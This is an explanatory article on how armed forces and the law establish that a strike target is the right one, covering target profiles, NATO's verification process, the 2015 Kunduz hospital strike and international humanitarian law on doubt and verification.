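# Target identification before a military strike: accuracy, verification and whether the target is the right one

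## What "the right target" means

Target identification means establishing, before a military strike, what an object is and whether the attacker should strike it. Intelligence analysts do part of this, sometimes weeks ahead, using satellite images and intercepted calls. Lawyers and commanders do another part when they decide what may go on a target list, and a pilot or drone crew usually does the last part while viewing the object on a screen. Software is now used at every stage, and in some weapons it makes the final match without human involvement.

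When makers of guided weapons advertise accuracy, they usually mean only how close the weapon lands to its aim point. A bomb that lands two metres from its coordinates is accurate in that sense even if the coordinates belong to a clinic. Richard Moyes distinguishes two kinds of failure in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons. With guns, artillery shells and ordinary bombs, a commander chooses a place and time for the attack. The attack can go wrong because faulty intelligence led the commander to choose the wrong place, or because a mechanical fault sends the weapon somewhere else. Better guidance fixes the mechanical fault, but if the intelligence is wrong, it makes the weapon more likely to hit the wrong place.

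### Three questions about one object

Whether someone chose the aim point rightly depends on three separate questions:

1. Is the object of the type that the analyst or the system says it is?
2. May the attacker lawfully strike it now?
3. Is it the object that somebody approved?

Suppose the order is to destroy a mobile rocket launcher. Rocket launchers as a class are lawful targets, and nobody disputes it. But as the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out, that tells the attacker nothing about whether the thing a sensor has just picked up is a launcher or a lorry. (In his shorter version of the argument, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lorry becomes an ice-cream van.)

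Whether a target is lawful depends on whether it is a military objective and whether it has some special protection. A military objective contributes effectively to military action, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. This status can change over time. Sari cites an example from the British military manual, an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. The building still looks the same, so a system that recognised it correctly before the move will also recognise it correctly afterwards, when attacking it would be unlawful.

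Approval is a separate matter because it applies to a particular object. Sari notes that estimating the civilian harm from a strike, or its military value, requires knowing the actual target's location and immediate surroundings. A second launcher three streets away may also be a military objective, but nobody has checked what is next to it. Individuation means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one checked earlier. When the target is a person, this means confirming their identity. The Norwegian manual, which Sari also cites, requires planners of such an attack to locate "the right person".

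Before firing, armed forces make a last check, called positive identification, which should give reasonable certainty that the object in view is a valid military objective. But Sari cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof, who observed that a crew can sometimes satisfy the formal procedure with a single intelligence source that gives no information about the object's legal status.

### Detection, classification and target profiles

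Machines mostly work on identifying an object's type, and they do this in steps. Detection establishes that something is present in sensor data, such as a warm patch in a thermal image or a radar pulse above the background noise, but not what it is. Classification assigns the detected object to a type, such as truck or rocket launcher. To do this, the system compares the object with a target profile, which is a stored description of image features, radar signal or behaviour.

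Moyes defines a target profile as a "pattern of sensor data that is taken to represent a target", and this representation can be loose. The profile for a typical anti-personnel mine is a single weight threshold. The mine explodes if something presses on it with more than about 10 kg, compared with about 150 kg for an anti-vehicle mine. The anti-personnel mine is meant for soldiers, but children and livestock also fit its profile. More elaborate weapons use the heat-shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of an incoming missile, and in each case what fits the profile differs somewhat from what the user means to hit.

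That gap produces errors even when nothing malfunctions. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that seeks the heat of vehicle engines. A commander releases it to destroy enemy armour in an area that also contains civilian vehicles. Every civilian car it hits correctly matches the weapon's target profile, because a car engine is hot. Narrowing the profile helps, but the weapon will then pass over real targets whose sensor data do not fit closely enough. A cruder profile catches more of them but needs much tighter limits on where the weapon is used.

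Profiles also differ in how directly they relate to the legally relevant fact. Sari contrasts a weapon that homes on the emissions of hostile air-defence radars with one that recognises vehicles from learned visual features. The radar's emissions themselves put it in the target category. The visual features are proxy features, observable traits that stand in for the legally relevant fact, so the second weapon can be only as reliable as the link between those traits and that fact.

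Two sorts of system make such comparisons. A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for the people who decide on an attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when it relied on hand-built decision trees. The paper argues that a criticism of one type of military system will not always hold for another. The same is true of reassurances, because at least one person must accept a decision-support system's false match before it leads to an attack, while an autonomous weapon can act on a false match without that check.

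### Five meanings of "identification"

In ordinary speech, "identified" can answer any of the three questions, and the word is ambiguous among specialists too. From 2024 to 2026 a UN body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), tried to agree on elements of a possible instrument on these weapons. The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The May draft had left out "identify", and the December draft restored it. Sari reviewed the record of the debates and found that delegations had used the word in at least five senses.

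In its weakest sense, identifying a target means detecting it. When the United States told the group that these weapons need cameras or radar to find possible targets, identifying meant little more than picking an object out of the background. Identifying can also mean confirming a preselected target, where somebody has already chosen one particular object and the weapon recognises it on arrival.

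Today "identification" mainly means matching a profile. A definition proposed to the group in September 2025 described a system that scans its surroundings and matches a person or object against a predetermined target profile. The December draft restored the verb "identify" but not the definition. "Identification" can also mean building target categories. People finish that work before launch, deciding which classes of object to attack and constructing the profiles with no individual object in view.

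Lastly, legal classification is the judgement that an object is a military objective. Some delegations had this in mind when they welcomed the return of "identify" in early 2026, because they thought it brought the text closer to the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. But "identify" is mostly used to mean recognising an object's type. Even a perfect match to a target profile does not settle whether the target is lawful, and only the confirmation of a preselected target bears on whether this is the object that somebody approved.

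The group's chair tried to clarify this in a 2025 background paper that sorted identification into three types: work done before activation, a broad range of work done after it, and the mere recognition of an intended target. The second type is not much help because it covers everything from deciding whether a newly found object is a legitimate target, which is a legal judgement, to recognising one that a human has already picked, which is pattern matching.

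The group did make progress on distinguishing between choosing an object and choosing a category. In September 2026, its chair put an understanding on record, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that understanding, personnel have determined a "specific group of targets" if they pick out a particular enemy formation, but not if they name a class of objects and let the system determine which members of it to attack. In the second case, the weapon counts as autonomous. The question about the approved object has to change for such a weapon, because people approved only a category. Sari argues that the weapon itself must then pick out individual objects, because there is no object yet to examine when the weapon is activated.

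The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to another United Nations transcript. The report has not led to treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the review conference in November settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided.

### What 98% accuracy leaves out

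This ambiguity causes practical problems when accuracy is reported as a number. A supplier might report "98% identification accuracy" for a system that recognises military vehicles. The engineers probably showed the software a few thousand labelled images and counted how often its answer matched the label, which tests profile matching. A procurement officer may think the figure refers to detection, meaning that the system detects 98 of every 100 vehicles. A commander may expect 98 of every 100 strikes to hit the object specified in the order, and a minister may tell parliament that 98 of every 100 targets are lawful.

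No score on the test could have supported the commander's reading or the minister's, though neither they nor anyone else in this example is lying. The answer key records only vehicle types, not whether a vehicle is now being used as an ambulance or whether it is the one somebody approved as a target the night before.

The same mistake is easy to make with real systems. According to Sari's account of the press coverage, Habsora, an Israeli system that suggests targets, checks whether a flagged telephone number is at a particular address. A correct result establishes that the telephone is there, but not who is holding it or whether that person is a lawful target.

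The chain rule of probability, which gives the chance that several things are all true, shows how much can go missing between the advertised figure and the outcome:

P(right target) = P(type correct) × P(lawful, given type) × P(approved object, given both)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system identifies the type of object correctly in 98% of strikes. Of those correctly identified objects, 90% are lawful targets at that moment, and 95% of those lawful targets are the object that somebody approved. All three conditions then hold in about 84% of strikes (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84).

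Of 1,000 strikes, 20 hit an object of the wrong type, 98 hit an object of the right type that the attacker could not lawfully strike, and 44 hit a lawful target that nobody had approved. The recognition software accounts for 20 of these 162 wrong targets. Perfect recognition would raise the number of right targets from 838 to only 855. Halving the share of unlawful targets, perhaps by keeping the records more current, would raise it to about 884.

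Each later factor in the formula applies only to the objects that passed the earlier ones. The three kinds of error therefore need not be independent, but a 90% from one campaign cannot be combined with a 95% from another. The 98% has to be the share of struck objects that really were what the system reported, which a laboratory score does not directly give. A supplier can at least measure recognition on a test range. The other two factors depend on the records, people and procedures around the system, and they can change from one operation to the next even with the same software.

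The formula is arguably too strict, because it counts a strike as a failure even if the "launcher" turns out to be an enemy ammunition lorry, which is also a military objective. Counting every object that was a lawful target would add back the 44 unapproved ones, giving 882 out of 1,000, plus however many of the 20 misrecognised objects happened to be lawful. That is a reasonable count, but it includes successes that were due to luck, because nobody had checked those objects or what stood beside them.

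The three errors look quite different on the ground. The cases in this table are invented.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong type | The system labels a lorry loaded with drainpipes a rocket launcher. |
| Right type, but protected | The vehicle is an army truck, as reported, but it is serving as a marked ambulance. |
| Lawful, but not the approved object | Commanders approve a launcher in an orchard, and the weapon locks on to another one 300 metres away. |

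## How a target is verified before a strike

Armed forces try to catch these errors through a chain of reviews that can begin in peacetime. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out the alliance's version, which relies heavily on the United States. NATO's target database derives mainly from an American one, and its staff estimate civilian harm by an American method. The full procedure, called deliberate targeting, is for targets that planners know about in advance. Targets found too late for this go through dynamic targeting, which compresses the same checks.

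In a hypothetical case, NATO is fighting an enemy brigade around a town, and an analyst suspects that the brigade runs its command post from an old seed warehouse on the northern edge. A primary school stands 150 metres away. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments take their joint decisions, has already approved enemy headquarters as a class of target. Sari treats that approval as the first in a series of filters that each remove some candidates, and the warehouse still has to pass the others.

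### From suspicion to target folder

In target discovery, intelligence staff locate and identify things of possible interest. Here they have intercepted military radio traffic from the area on several nights, and a satellite image shows two new aerials on the warehouse roof. The staff look up the building in NATO's integrated database, which should hold every entity in the alliance's area of intelligence interest, including both potential targets and entities on the no-strike list. If an aid agency rents the warehouse, finding out at this stage wastes the least work. If nothing rules the warehouse out, the staff start a record on it.

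Basic target development fills in that record under five headings: identification, location, function, significance and description. Analysts can get the location and description from the image. Function is harder because they usually cannot see it directly. Working it out "can often entail speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning", according to the previous edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. An analyst can see the aerials but has to infer that officers underneath them are directing a brigade, and a taxi company's dispatch office could look the same in a photograph. A mistake about function is serious because the U.S. Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) defines a target by the function it performs for the adversary.

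In intermediate target development, analysts finish describing what the building does. They also estimate what the enemy would lose if it were destroyed and how the enemy might compensate. This should rule out places that no longer matter, such as a headquarters whose staff left last week. When the target is a military unit, NATO lets the commander decide whether to carry out this stage.

The results go into an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence from all sources. NATO keeps this folder as an operational record. Most people who later review the warehouse will know it only through the folder.

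### Vetting and validation

In quality control, intelligence staff at least one level of command above the task force coordinate a review of the evidence. They look for agreement among a wider group of specialists about what the building is for. A specialist might notice that the intercepts locate the transmitter only to within 200 metres, an area that includes the warehouse, a garage and the school. If the folder meets the standard, the warehouse goes on the candidate target list. NATO calls quality control a risk management process, meaning that it informs the later decision, and a folder can pass with doubts remaining.

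Validation is a review of the proposed attack. The task force commander, or a staff branch acting for them, chairs a Target Validation Board with operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board decides whether attacking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. It might learn, for instance, that the ground floor houses a clinic. NATO also expects validation to cover the accuracy and credibility of the sources, so the two reviews overlap. However, the board gets only an overview of the intelligence.

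American doctrine divides the work more sharply into vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence analysts assess whether the information behind a target is accurate and current. In validation, the command confirms that an attack fits its guidance, the law and the rules of engagement. NATO removed references to vetting from the 2021 edition of its doctrine because it considers vetting a national responsibility, although one "vetted" remains in the chapter on target lists. Member nations may run their own quality control before nominating a target, but NATO does not require it.

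Lawyers advise the board that the attack is lawful if the target folder is accurate, and vetting checks whether it is. If a command treats vetting as optional and skips it, the board can give a target legal approval that later readers mistake for confirmation of the facts. Suppose 100 well-presented folders reach a board and 10 rest on outdated intelligence. Validation alone might pass all 10, while vetting that caught 7 would leave 3.

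The U.S. Air Force released a new edition of its targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026. According to the service's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the edition incorporates updates to joint doctrine, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements for mitigating and responding to civilian harm. Eight days earlier, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) had written in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon had scrapped its civilian-harm policies and eliminated the associated posts, after hiring about 166 people for the work. Both accounts can be true, because a service can add a requirement to its doctrine while the department cuts the staff who would help units meet it.

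### Target lists and the no-strike list

The warehouse's progress now shows in which list it is on.

| List | Why an entry is on it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | Analysts have developed it far enough for validation | Nothing yet |
| Joint target list | The board has validated it | Further planning |
| Restricted target list | The board has validated it, but someone has set limits | Action within those limits, once approved |
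| Joint prioritized target list | The commander has approved it | Engagement: the list is a formal order |
| No-strike list | Law or policy protects it | No attack unless it loses that protection |

Because of the school, the board puts the warehouse on the restricted list and allows an attack only at night. NATO requires such an entry to specify the exact restriction, how long it lasts and who may lift it.

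The no-strike list covers places such as hospitals, schools and churches. Some entries reflect policy as well as law. For example, most NATO members have endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration, a political commitment to protect education in wartime. If the Council or NATO's supreme commander in Europe put a place on the list, the task force needs approval to remove it.

The allies disagree about when a place may come off the no-strike list. Under NATO's text, intelligence must indicate that the enemy is using the place in a way contrary to its protected function, and that function must have stopped. An empty hospital used as a command post can therefore become a target, but one that still treats patients keeps its protected status. The United States entered a formal reservation against this passage, arguing that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that NATO's wording would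 let an enemy shield a command post by placing it in a working hospital. Two allies with the same intelligence about a hospital could therefore disagree about whether it belongs on the list.

Another weakness of the no-strike list is that NATO draws its first entries from the same integrated database that supplies potential targets. If the database wrongly records a school as part of a barracks, the school can become a potential target and also be missing from the no-strike list. Crootof thinks bad data probably led to the 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Three independent reviewers who each catch half of all errors would let only one in eight through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), but if all three rely on the same false entry, they may all miss the error.

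### The commander's approval

Before the commander decides, specialists measure the warehouse's coordinates precisely enough for a guided weapon, choose the weapon and estimate the damage to everything nearby. NATO cannot measure coordinates this precisely itself and relies on its members to do it. The damage estimate informs the commander's judgement, but the commander must still decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This stage should stop an attack on a lawful target if the surroundings or the chosen weapon make the attack unsuitable.

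If the estimated harm exceeds the commander's delegated authority, the decision goes to the supreme commander or the Council. The country whose aircraft would carry out the attack can also refuse. In this example, the commander approves the warehouse as a target, and it goes on the joint prioritized target list. The approval covers one building at one set of coordinates, with a known distance to the school.

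### Positive identification

Days may pass before the attack, so the crew has to check again. NATO's definition of positive identification names two components, function and location. The crew should therefore establish that this is the building at the approved coordinates and that it is still a command post. NATO lists several means:

- **Visual recognition.** The crew compares what it sees, by eye or through a camera, with the description and images it has. This works better for a tank than for a command post, which may look like any other building.
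- **Electronic support.** Receivers pick up radio and radar signals. Brigade traffic from the warehouse tonight would be good evidence of its function. Silence would prove little, because a careful headquarters puts its transmitters somewhere else.
- **Identification friend or foe.** One aircraft or ship sends a coded query and a friendly transponder answers it. A correct answer identifies a friend. No answer could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.
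- **Non-cooperative target recognition.** The system uses features that the object reveals without answering anything, such as the radar reflections from an aircraft's turning engine blades.
- **Biometrics.** When the target is a person, a device may compare a face or fingerprints with a stored record.

Only the first two help much with a warehouse. The crew can confirm the location fairly well, but it depends largely on the analysts' earlier work to know what the building is used for. If the crew sees families carrying bedding into the building, it should still suspend the attack, because NATO requires a halt once it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one.

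Sari describes positive identification as confirming that the object is the validated target, whereas NATO's definition refers only to a valid military objective. This difference matters little for a building, because its coordinates link it to its target folder, but it matters much more for a target that can move.

### Dynamic targeting

At dusk, before the attack, three trucks leave the warehouse, one of them towing an aerial mast. The command post has moved, and the folder now describes a seed warehouse. Planners often handle mobile targets through the deliberate cycle, and the Air Force warns against equating "dynamic" with "mobile". Sometimes they even prepare an attack in advance and wait for the target to appear, which NATO calls an on-call target. These trucks, however, moved too late for any such plan, so the staff turn to a seven-step sequence:

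1. **Find.** A sensor detects the convoy, and staff decide whether it deserves a change of plan.
2. **Fix.** More focused sensors identify the trucks and establish their position. Staff make a first assessment of the risks and work out how long the opportunity will last.
3. **Track.** Sensors follow the trucks continuously, and staff build up a picture of civilian activity around them.
4. **Target.** Staff check the rules of engagement, the likely civilian harm and the position of friendly forces. They choose the weapon, and whoever holds the authority gives final approval.
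5. **Engage.** The crew attacks while others keep watching the target and its surroundings.
6. **Exploit.** The force uses any opportunity that the attack has opened.
7. **Assess.** Analysts establish what the weapon did and whether a second attack is necessary.

The first four steps must serve the same purpose as the folder, the board and the commander's approval, sometimes within minutes. How much is lost depends on what the staff already knew. If analysts had a file on the brigade's mobile headquarters, much of the target development is already done. If the trucks are unexpected, staff must develop, validate and prioritise the target on the spot. Sari quotes American joint doctrine from 2018, which accepts that analysts might describe such targets in less detail.

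NATO is also willing to accept more risk for time-sensitive targets, those important enough to warrant an immediate response. It tries to make up for the lost time by making some decisions in advance. A matrix sets out which kinds of target qualify, who may approve an attack and how much collateral damage that person may authorise. This reduces debate when a target appears, but the advance approval applies to a kind of target and is given before anyone has examined the particular target or its surroundings.

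The pace of a campaign alone does not show how much time analysts spent checking each target. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration, reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that American forces used AI in striking 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. That is roughly one target every three minutes, but analysts could have prepared the folders for many of those targets long before the strikes.

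### When a tracked object disappears

Crews use tracking to tell a moving target apart from similar objects. A truck has no fixed coordinates to tie it to an approval, and often no mark that separates it from others of its type. Establishing that it is the approved truck therefore depends on continuous observation from the moment somebody identified it. The Air Force's 2026 edition defines its own term, "target custody". In general military usage, custody means keeping track of an object's identity and position over time.

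Suppose the truck with the mast drops its trailer and drives into a covered market. Ten minutes later, three trucks of the same model leave by different exits. The drone crew can classify all three correctly but would have only a 1 in 3 chance of picking the right one at random. Classification software that reports only a truck's model cannot improve those odds.

A distinguishing feature helps. Say the original truck had a broken tail light, and 1 in 10 trucks of that model has one. If the crew sees a broken light on one truck and cannot see the backs of the others, the probability that it has the original follows from Bayes' rule:

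P(original | broken light) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83

This assumes that each of the three was equally likely to be the original before anyone saw the light. The probability is far better than one third, but there is still about a one in six chance that the crew is following somebody else. The risk of error also grows with each interruption. If a crew recovers the right vehicle 90% of the time after each interruption, it has the right one only about 73% of the time after three (0.9³).

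When the crew loses sight of the truck, it should therefore go back to "find" and "fix" and establish the identity again, because positive identification includes knowing where the target is. The crew can be tempted to apply the old identification to whatever comes out of the market, especially when the approval is about to expire.

### Kunduz, October 2015

An aircrew can lose track of a target even when it is a building. In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. At least 42 people died. The American commander on the ground had approved an attack on a different building, an Afghan intelligence service compound that the Taliban had captured.

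US Central Command released its investigation in April 2016. The investigators found that the crew had taken off early in response to an emergency call, without a full briefing and without the no-strike data that would have shown the hospital. During the flight, an equipment failure left the aircraft unable to send video or exchange electronic messages. After a missile threat, the crew moved to a more distant orbit, where the aircraft's targeting sensors were less accurate. When the crew entered the compound's coordinates, the sensors pointed to an open field more than 300 metres away.

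An American controller had also radioed the crew a description of the compound from Afghan forces. The hospital was the nearest large building that roughly matched it. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led the sensors to the correct compound, but the crew trusted the description and stayed with the hospital. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but did not notice that the coordinates matched it.

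Both components of positive identification had failed. The coordinates pointed to another building, and the evidence of function was a second-hand description, as the crew had seen no hostile activity at the hospital. Crootof blames confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous information as support for what one already believes. This explains well why the crew discounted the coordinates once the coordinates were working again, but not why the no-strike data was missing or why the check failed at Bagram, where staff had only to compare two locations.

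MSF published its own review in November 2015. The two sides agree that American forces had the hospital's location, which MSF had sent them again four days before the attack. The American investigators concluded that the crew could not make out any protective marking in the dark, while MSF staff reported that the hospital was one of the few lit buildings in the city and had the organisation's flags on its roof. Both could be right, because a thermal camera does not show the colours of a flag. The firing lasted about half an hour according to the Americans and about an hour according to MSF. During the attack, MSF staff telephoned military contacts to try to stop it.

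Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, and the military disciplined 16 people. Central Command held that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. MSF did not accept that the absence of intent settled the matter. It asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan to begin and did not get it.

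## What the law requires an attacker to verify

MSF and the American military were partly arguing about different things after Kunduz, because whether attackers checked a target well enough is a separate legal question from whether anyone committed a crime. The rule on checking is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it is not civilian or specially protected, and that no other rule of the Protocol prohibits attacking it.

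The article begins with whether the target is civilian. Sari finds this order illogical because the Protocol defines a civilian object as any object that is not a military objective. An attacker should therefore ask first whether the object qualifies as a military objective, and then whether another rule protects it.

At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry this duty. Most states now interpret the duty more broadly. Under the British military manual, anyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative can be responsible, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack.

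### The two-part test for objects

Article 52(2) defines a military objective in two parts. First, the object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Second, destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a guide to targeting law in the 2026 Iran war, gives examples of each kind of contribution. A warship is military by nature. A building can qualify by location if it overlooks a choke point. A civilian building qualifies by purpose, meaning its intended future use, when the enemy hardens it against attack and installs military communications. An apartment block qualifies by use while it houses troops. The seed warehouse in the previous section was a military objective only by use, so it became civilian again when the command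 post left, unless there was evidence that the brigade meant to return.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that lawyers often neglect the second part. They give the example of a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross later. The bridge may contribute to military action, but it can still be unclear whether destroying it would make any real difference to the enemy.

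States also disagree about how broadly to interpret the first part. The U.S. Department of Defense counts some "war-sustaining" economic objects, including oil installations, as military objectives, while many other states require a closer link to military action. Two allies could therefore agree on the facts about an oil export terminal but disagree about whether the law allows them to bomb it.

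### The rules on doubt, and whom they bind

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether a house, school, place of worship or similar object is in military use must presume that it is not. This presumption covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, although Schmitt and Schauss think doubt can rule out attacks on other objects too.

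The Protocol binds 174 states, but not the United States, Israel or Iran. Those three are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required. These rules include the duty to verify, according to the customary-law study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The two-part test is also widely accepted as customary law, and the Pentagon repeats it in its Law of War Manual.

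It is less settled whether the rules on doubt are part of customary law. The Pentagon said in the first edition of its manual, in 2015, that customary law did not presume persons or objects to be civilian. Its position on objects was odd. Michael Schmitt points out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that a 1996 protocol on landmines, which the United States joined in 1999, contains the same text as Article 52(3). When the administration sent that protocol to the Senate in 1997, it described the obligation as already part of customary law for all weapons.

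In its 2004 *Blaškić* appeal judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the presumption of civilian status as customary law for persons. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on the law of cyber operations, takes the same position on persons but reports no consensus among its experts about objects.

### The 2023 change in the American manual

The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023, when its General Counsel, Caroline Krass, announced in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the manual now described a "legal duty" to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. She added that the manual gives the Department's views, not necessarily those of the whole government. Sari was still citing this edition in August 2026.

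The new text also permits attacks despite "some doubt", under conditions described in *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024). Commanders must decide in good faith based on the information available, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other obligations to reduce the risk to civilians. Good faith means an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. Speculation is not enough, so a commander may not attack a man only because he is of military age.

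A new section of the manual lists examples of feasible precautions, such as checking target locations against no-strike lists, reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals, and confirming during a planned attack that the object is the intended one. Critics had wanted it to require "all feasible precautions", the Protocol's wording for the choice of weapons and tactics, but the Department left out "all".

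Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, called the new presumption a mistake in *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (Duke University, 2023) and thought it could endanger both civilians and troops. The Pentagon had argued in 2015 that a presumption might encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilian objects. Schmitt welcomed the change but conceded that the word "presumption" might make troops too cautious, because soldiers ask whether a target is lawful, not whether they have rebutted a presumption.

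The change in practice was probably smaller than the change in legal position. A 2019 handbook for the Army and Marine Corps already told troops to treat people and objects as civilian when in doubt, although it presented this as practice and policy.

### Four components of verification

Article 57 does not specify how to verify a target. The ICRC had proposed flexible wording so that each state could work out the details to suit its own forces. Sari identifies four components of the duty, but the text expressly mentions only one, legal characterization.

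An attacker must first gather information about the object and the surrounding military situation, because the two-part test depends on both. In its 1973 commentary on the draft, the ICRC treated a lack of any information about a military objective as a bar to attack.

**Reliability assessment** means judging how far to trust that information. Denmark's manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. An expert manual on air and missile warfare says attackers should allow for enemy disinformation.

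**Legal characterization** applies the two-part test and any special protection to the facts. **Individuation** then confirms that the object about to be struck is the one assessed in the earlier steps.

Sari maps the components onto NATO's targeting process roughly as follows.

| Component | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Target discovery and development | Find and fix |
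| Reliability assessment | Quality control (vetting, in American terms) | No separate step |
| Legal characterization | Validation, confirmed by the commander's approval | Target |
| Individuation | Positive identification | Positive identification, kept up by continuous tracking |

Sari holds that staff perform the same functions in both processes, but his account of dynamic targeting names no step that replaces quality control, hence the gap in the last column. Whoever approves the attack may have to judge the sources on the spot, with nobody outside the cell to challenge that judgment.

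No single stage fulfils the duty to verify, and validation may come weeks before the attack. In deliberate targeting, Sari considers the duty fully met only at positive identification, when someone links the verified target folder to the real object.

### Why a lawful category is not enough

Article 57 requires an attacker to verify the particular object to be attacked, so knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets is not enough. The text refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and Sari traces this focus on particular objects to a 1958 ICRC draft. The two-part test leads to the same conclusion because it depends on the "circumstances ruling at the time", which can be assessed only for a particular object.

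Courts have also looked at particular targets. In *Strugar*, a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected the defence's bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the tribunal's appeals judges refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful. The Israeli Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of a civilian said to be taking part in hostilities before that person could be attacked.

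This reading has consequences for weapons that find their own targets, because the operator has no particular object to verify at launch.

The duty also continues until the attack begins because, according to the 1973 commentary, earlier observations may turn out to be partly wrong and the situation may have changed since they were made. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting something on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. Norway requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. A separate rule in Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

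The duty to verify a target lasts until the attack, but it covers only what is feasible, so staff do not have to constantly repeat every check. They need to recheck a bunker deep inside a military base less often than a house that fighters recently used. An approval given on Monday is not enough on its own to justify a strike on Friday if a new image was available and nobody looked at it.

### How certain must an attacker be?

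The delegates who drafted the rules on doubt never settled how much doubt should prevent an attack. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person of doubtful status was a civilian until someone established otherwise. They also rejected a proposal from Belgium and Britain to lift the presumption of civilian status once there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act.

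National standards therefore differ, as Sari's survey of official manuals and the ICRC's 1987 commentary shows.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even "slight doubt" obliges the attacker to seek more information |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is a military objective |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | Civilian status gets the benefit only of "substantial doubt" |
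| United States | Honest and genuine belief, held in good faith and based on more than speculation |

Only Norway's standard converts readily into a number, a probability above 50% that the target is lawful. Suppose a commander correctly judges each of 100 targets 60% likely to be lawful and attacks them all. About 40 of the attacks will hit unlawful targets, even though every attack met the threshold when the commander approved it. Feasible precautions might have prevented some of those 40, so a probability threshold cannot replace the duty to investigate.

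The other standards are hard to rank. The British standard seems permissive, and the British manual adds that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Schmitt and Schauss infer that what counts as "substantial" doubt depends partly on the military situation. The American manual requires professional judgement that is reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere belief based on a rumour would fail, even though the American standard seems to concern only the commander's state of mind.

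Some of these phrases also appear in policy. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" before firing, as part of positive identification. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss argue that such rules can be stricter than the law, so a soldier who breaks one has not necessarily broken the law of armed conflict.

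The ICRC's "slight doubt" standard has attracted the most criticism. Critics object that intelligence in war is rarely complete and that some doubt will almost always remain when fighters hide among civilians. If slight doubt ruled out every attack, they argue, an army facing such an enemy could hardly fight. But the commentary's instruction is to seek more information, which is less drastic than a ban on attacking. A drone crew with six hours of fuel and no urgent threat can usually look again, while a platoon under mortar fire may not have time. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC accepted that the standard must reflect the certainty attackers can reasonably achieve in the circumstances.

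### A sliding threshold

Schmitt and Schauss propose to drop the search for one fixed level. In their view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty as the value of the target rises, and less as the harm from a mistake rises. They express the comparison as an inequality:

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

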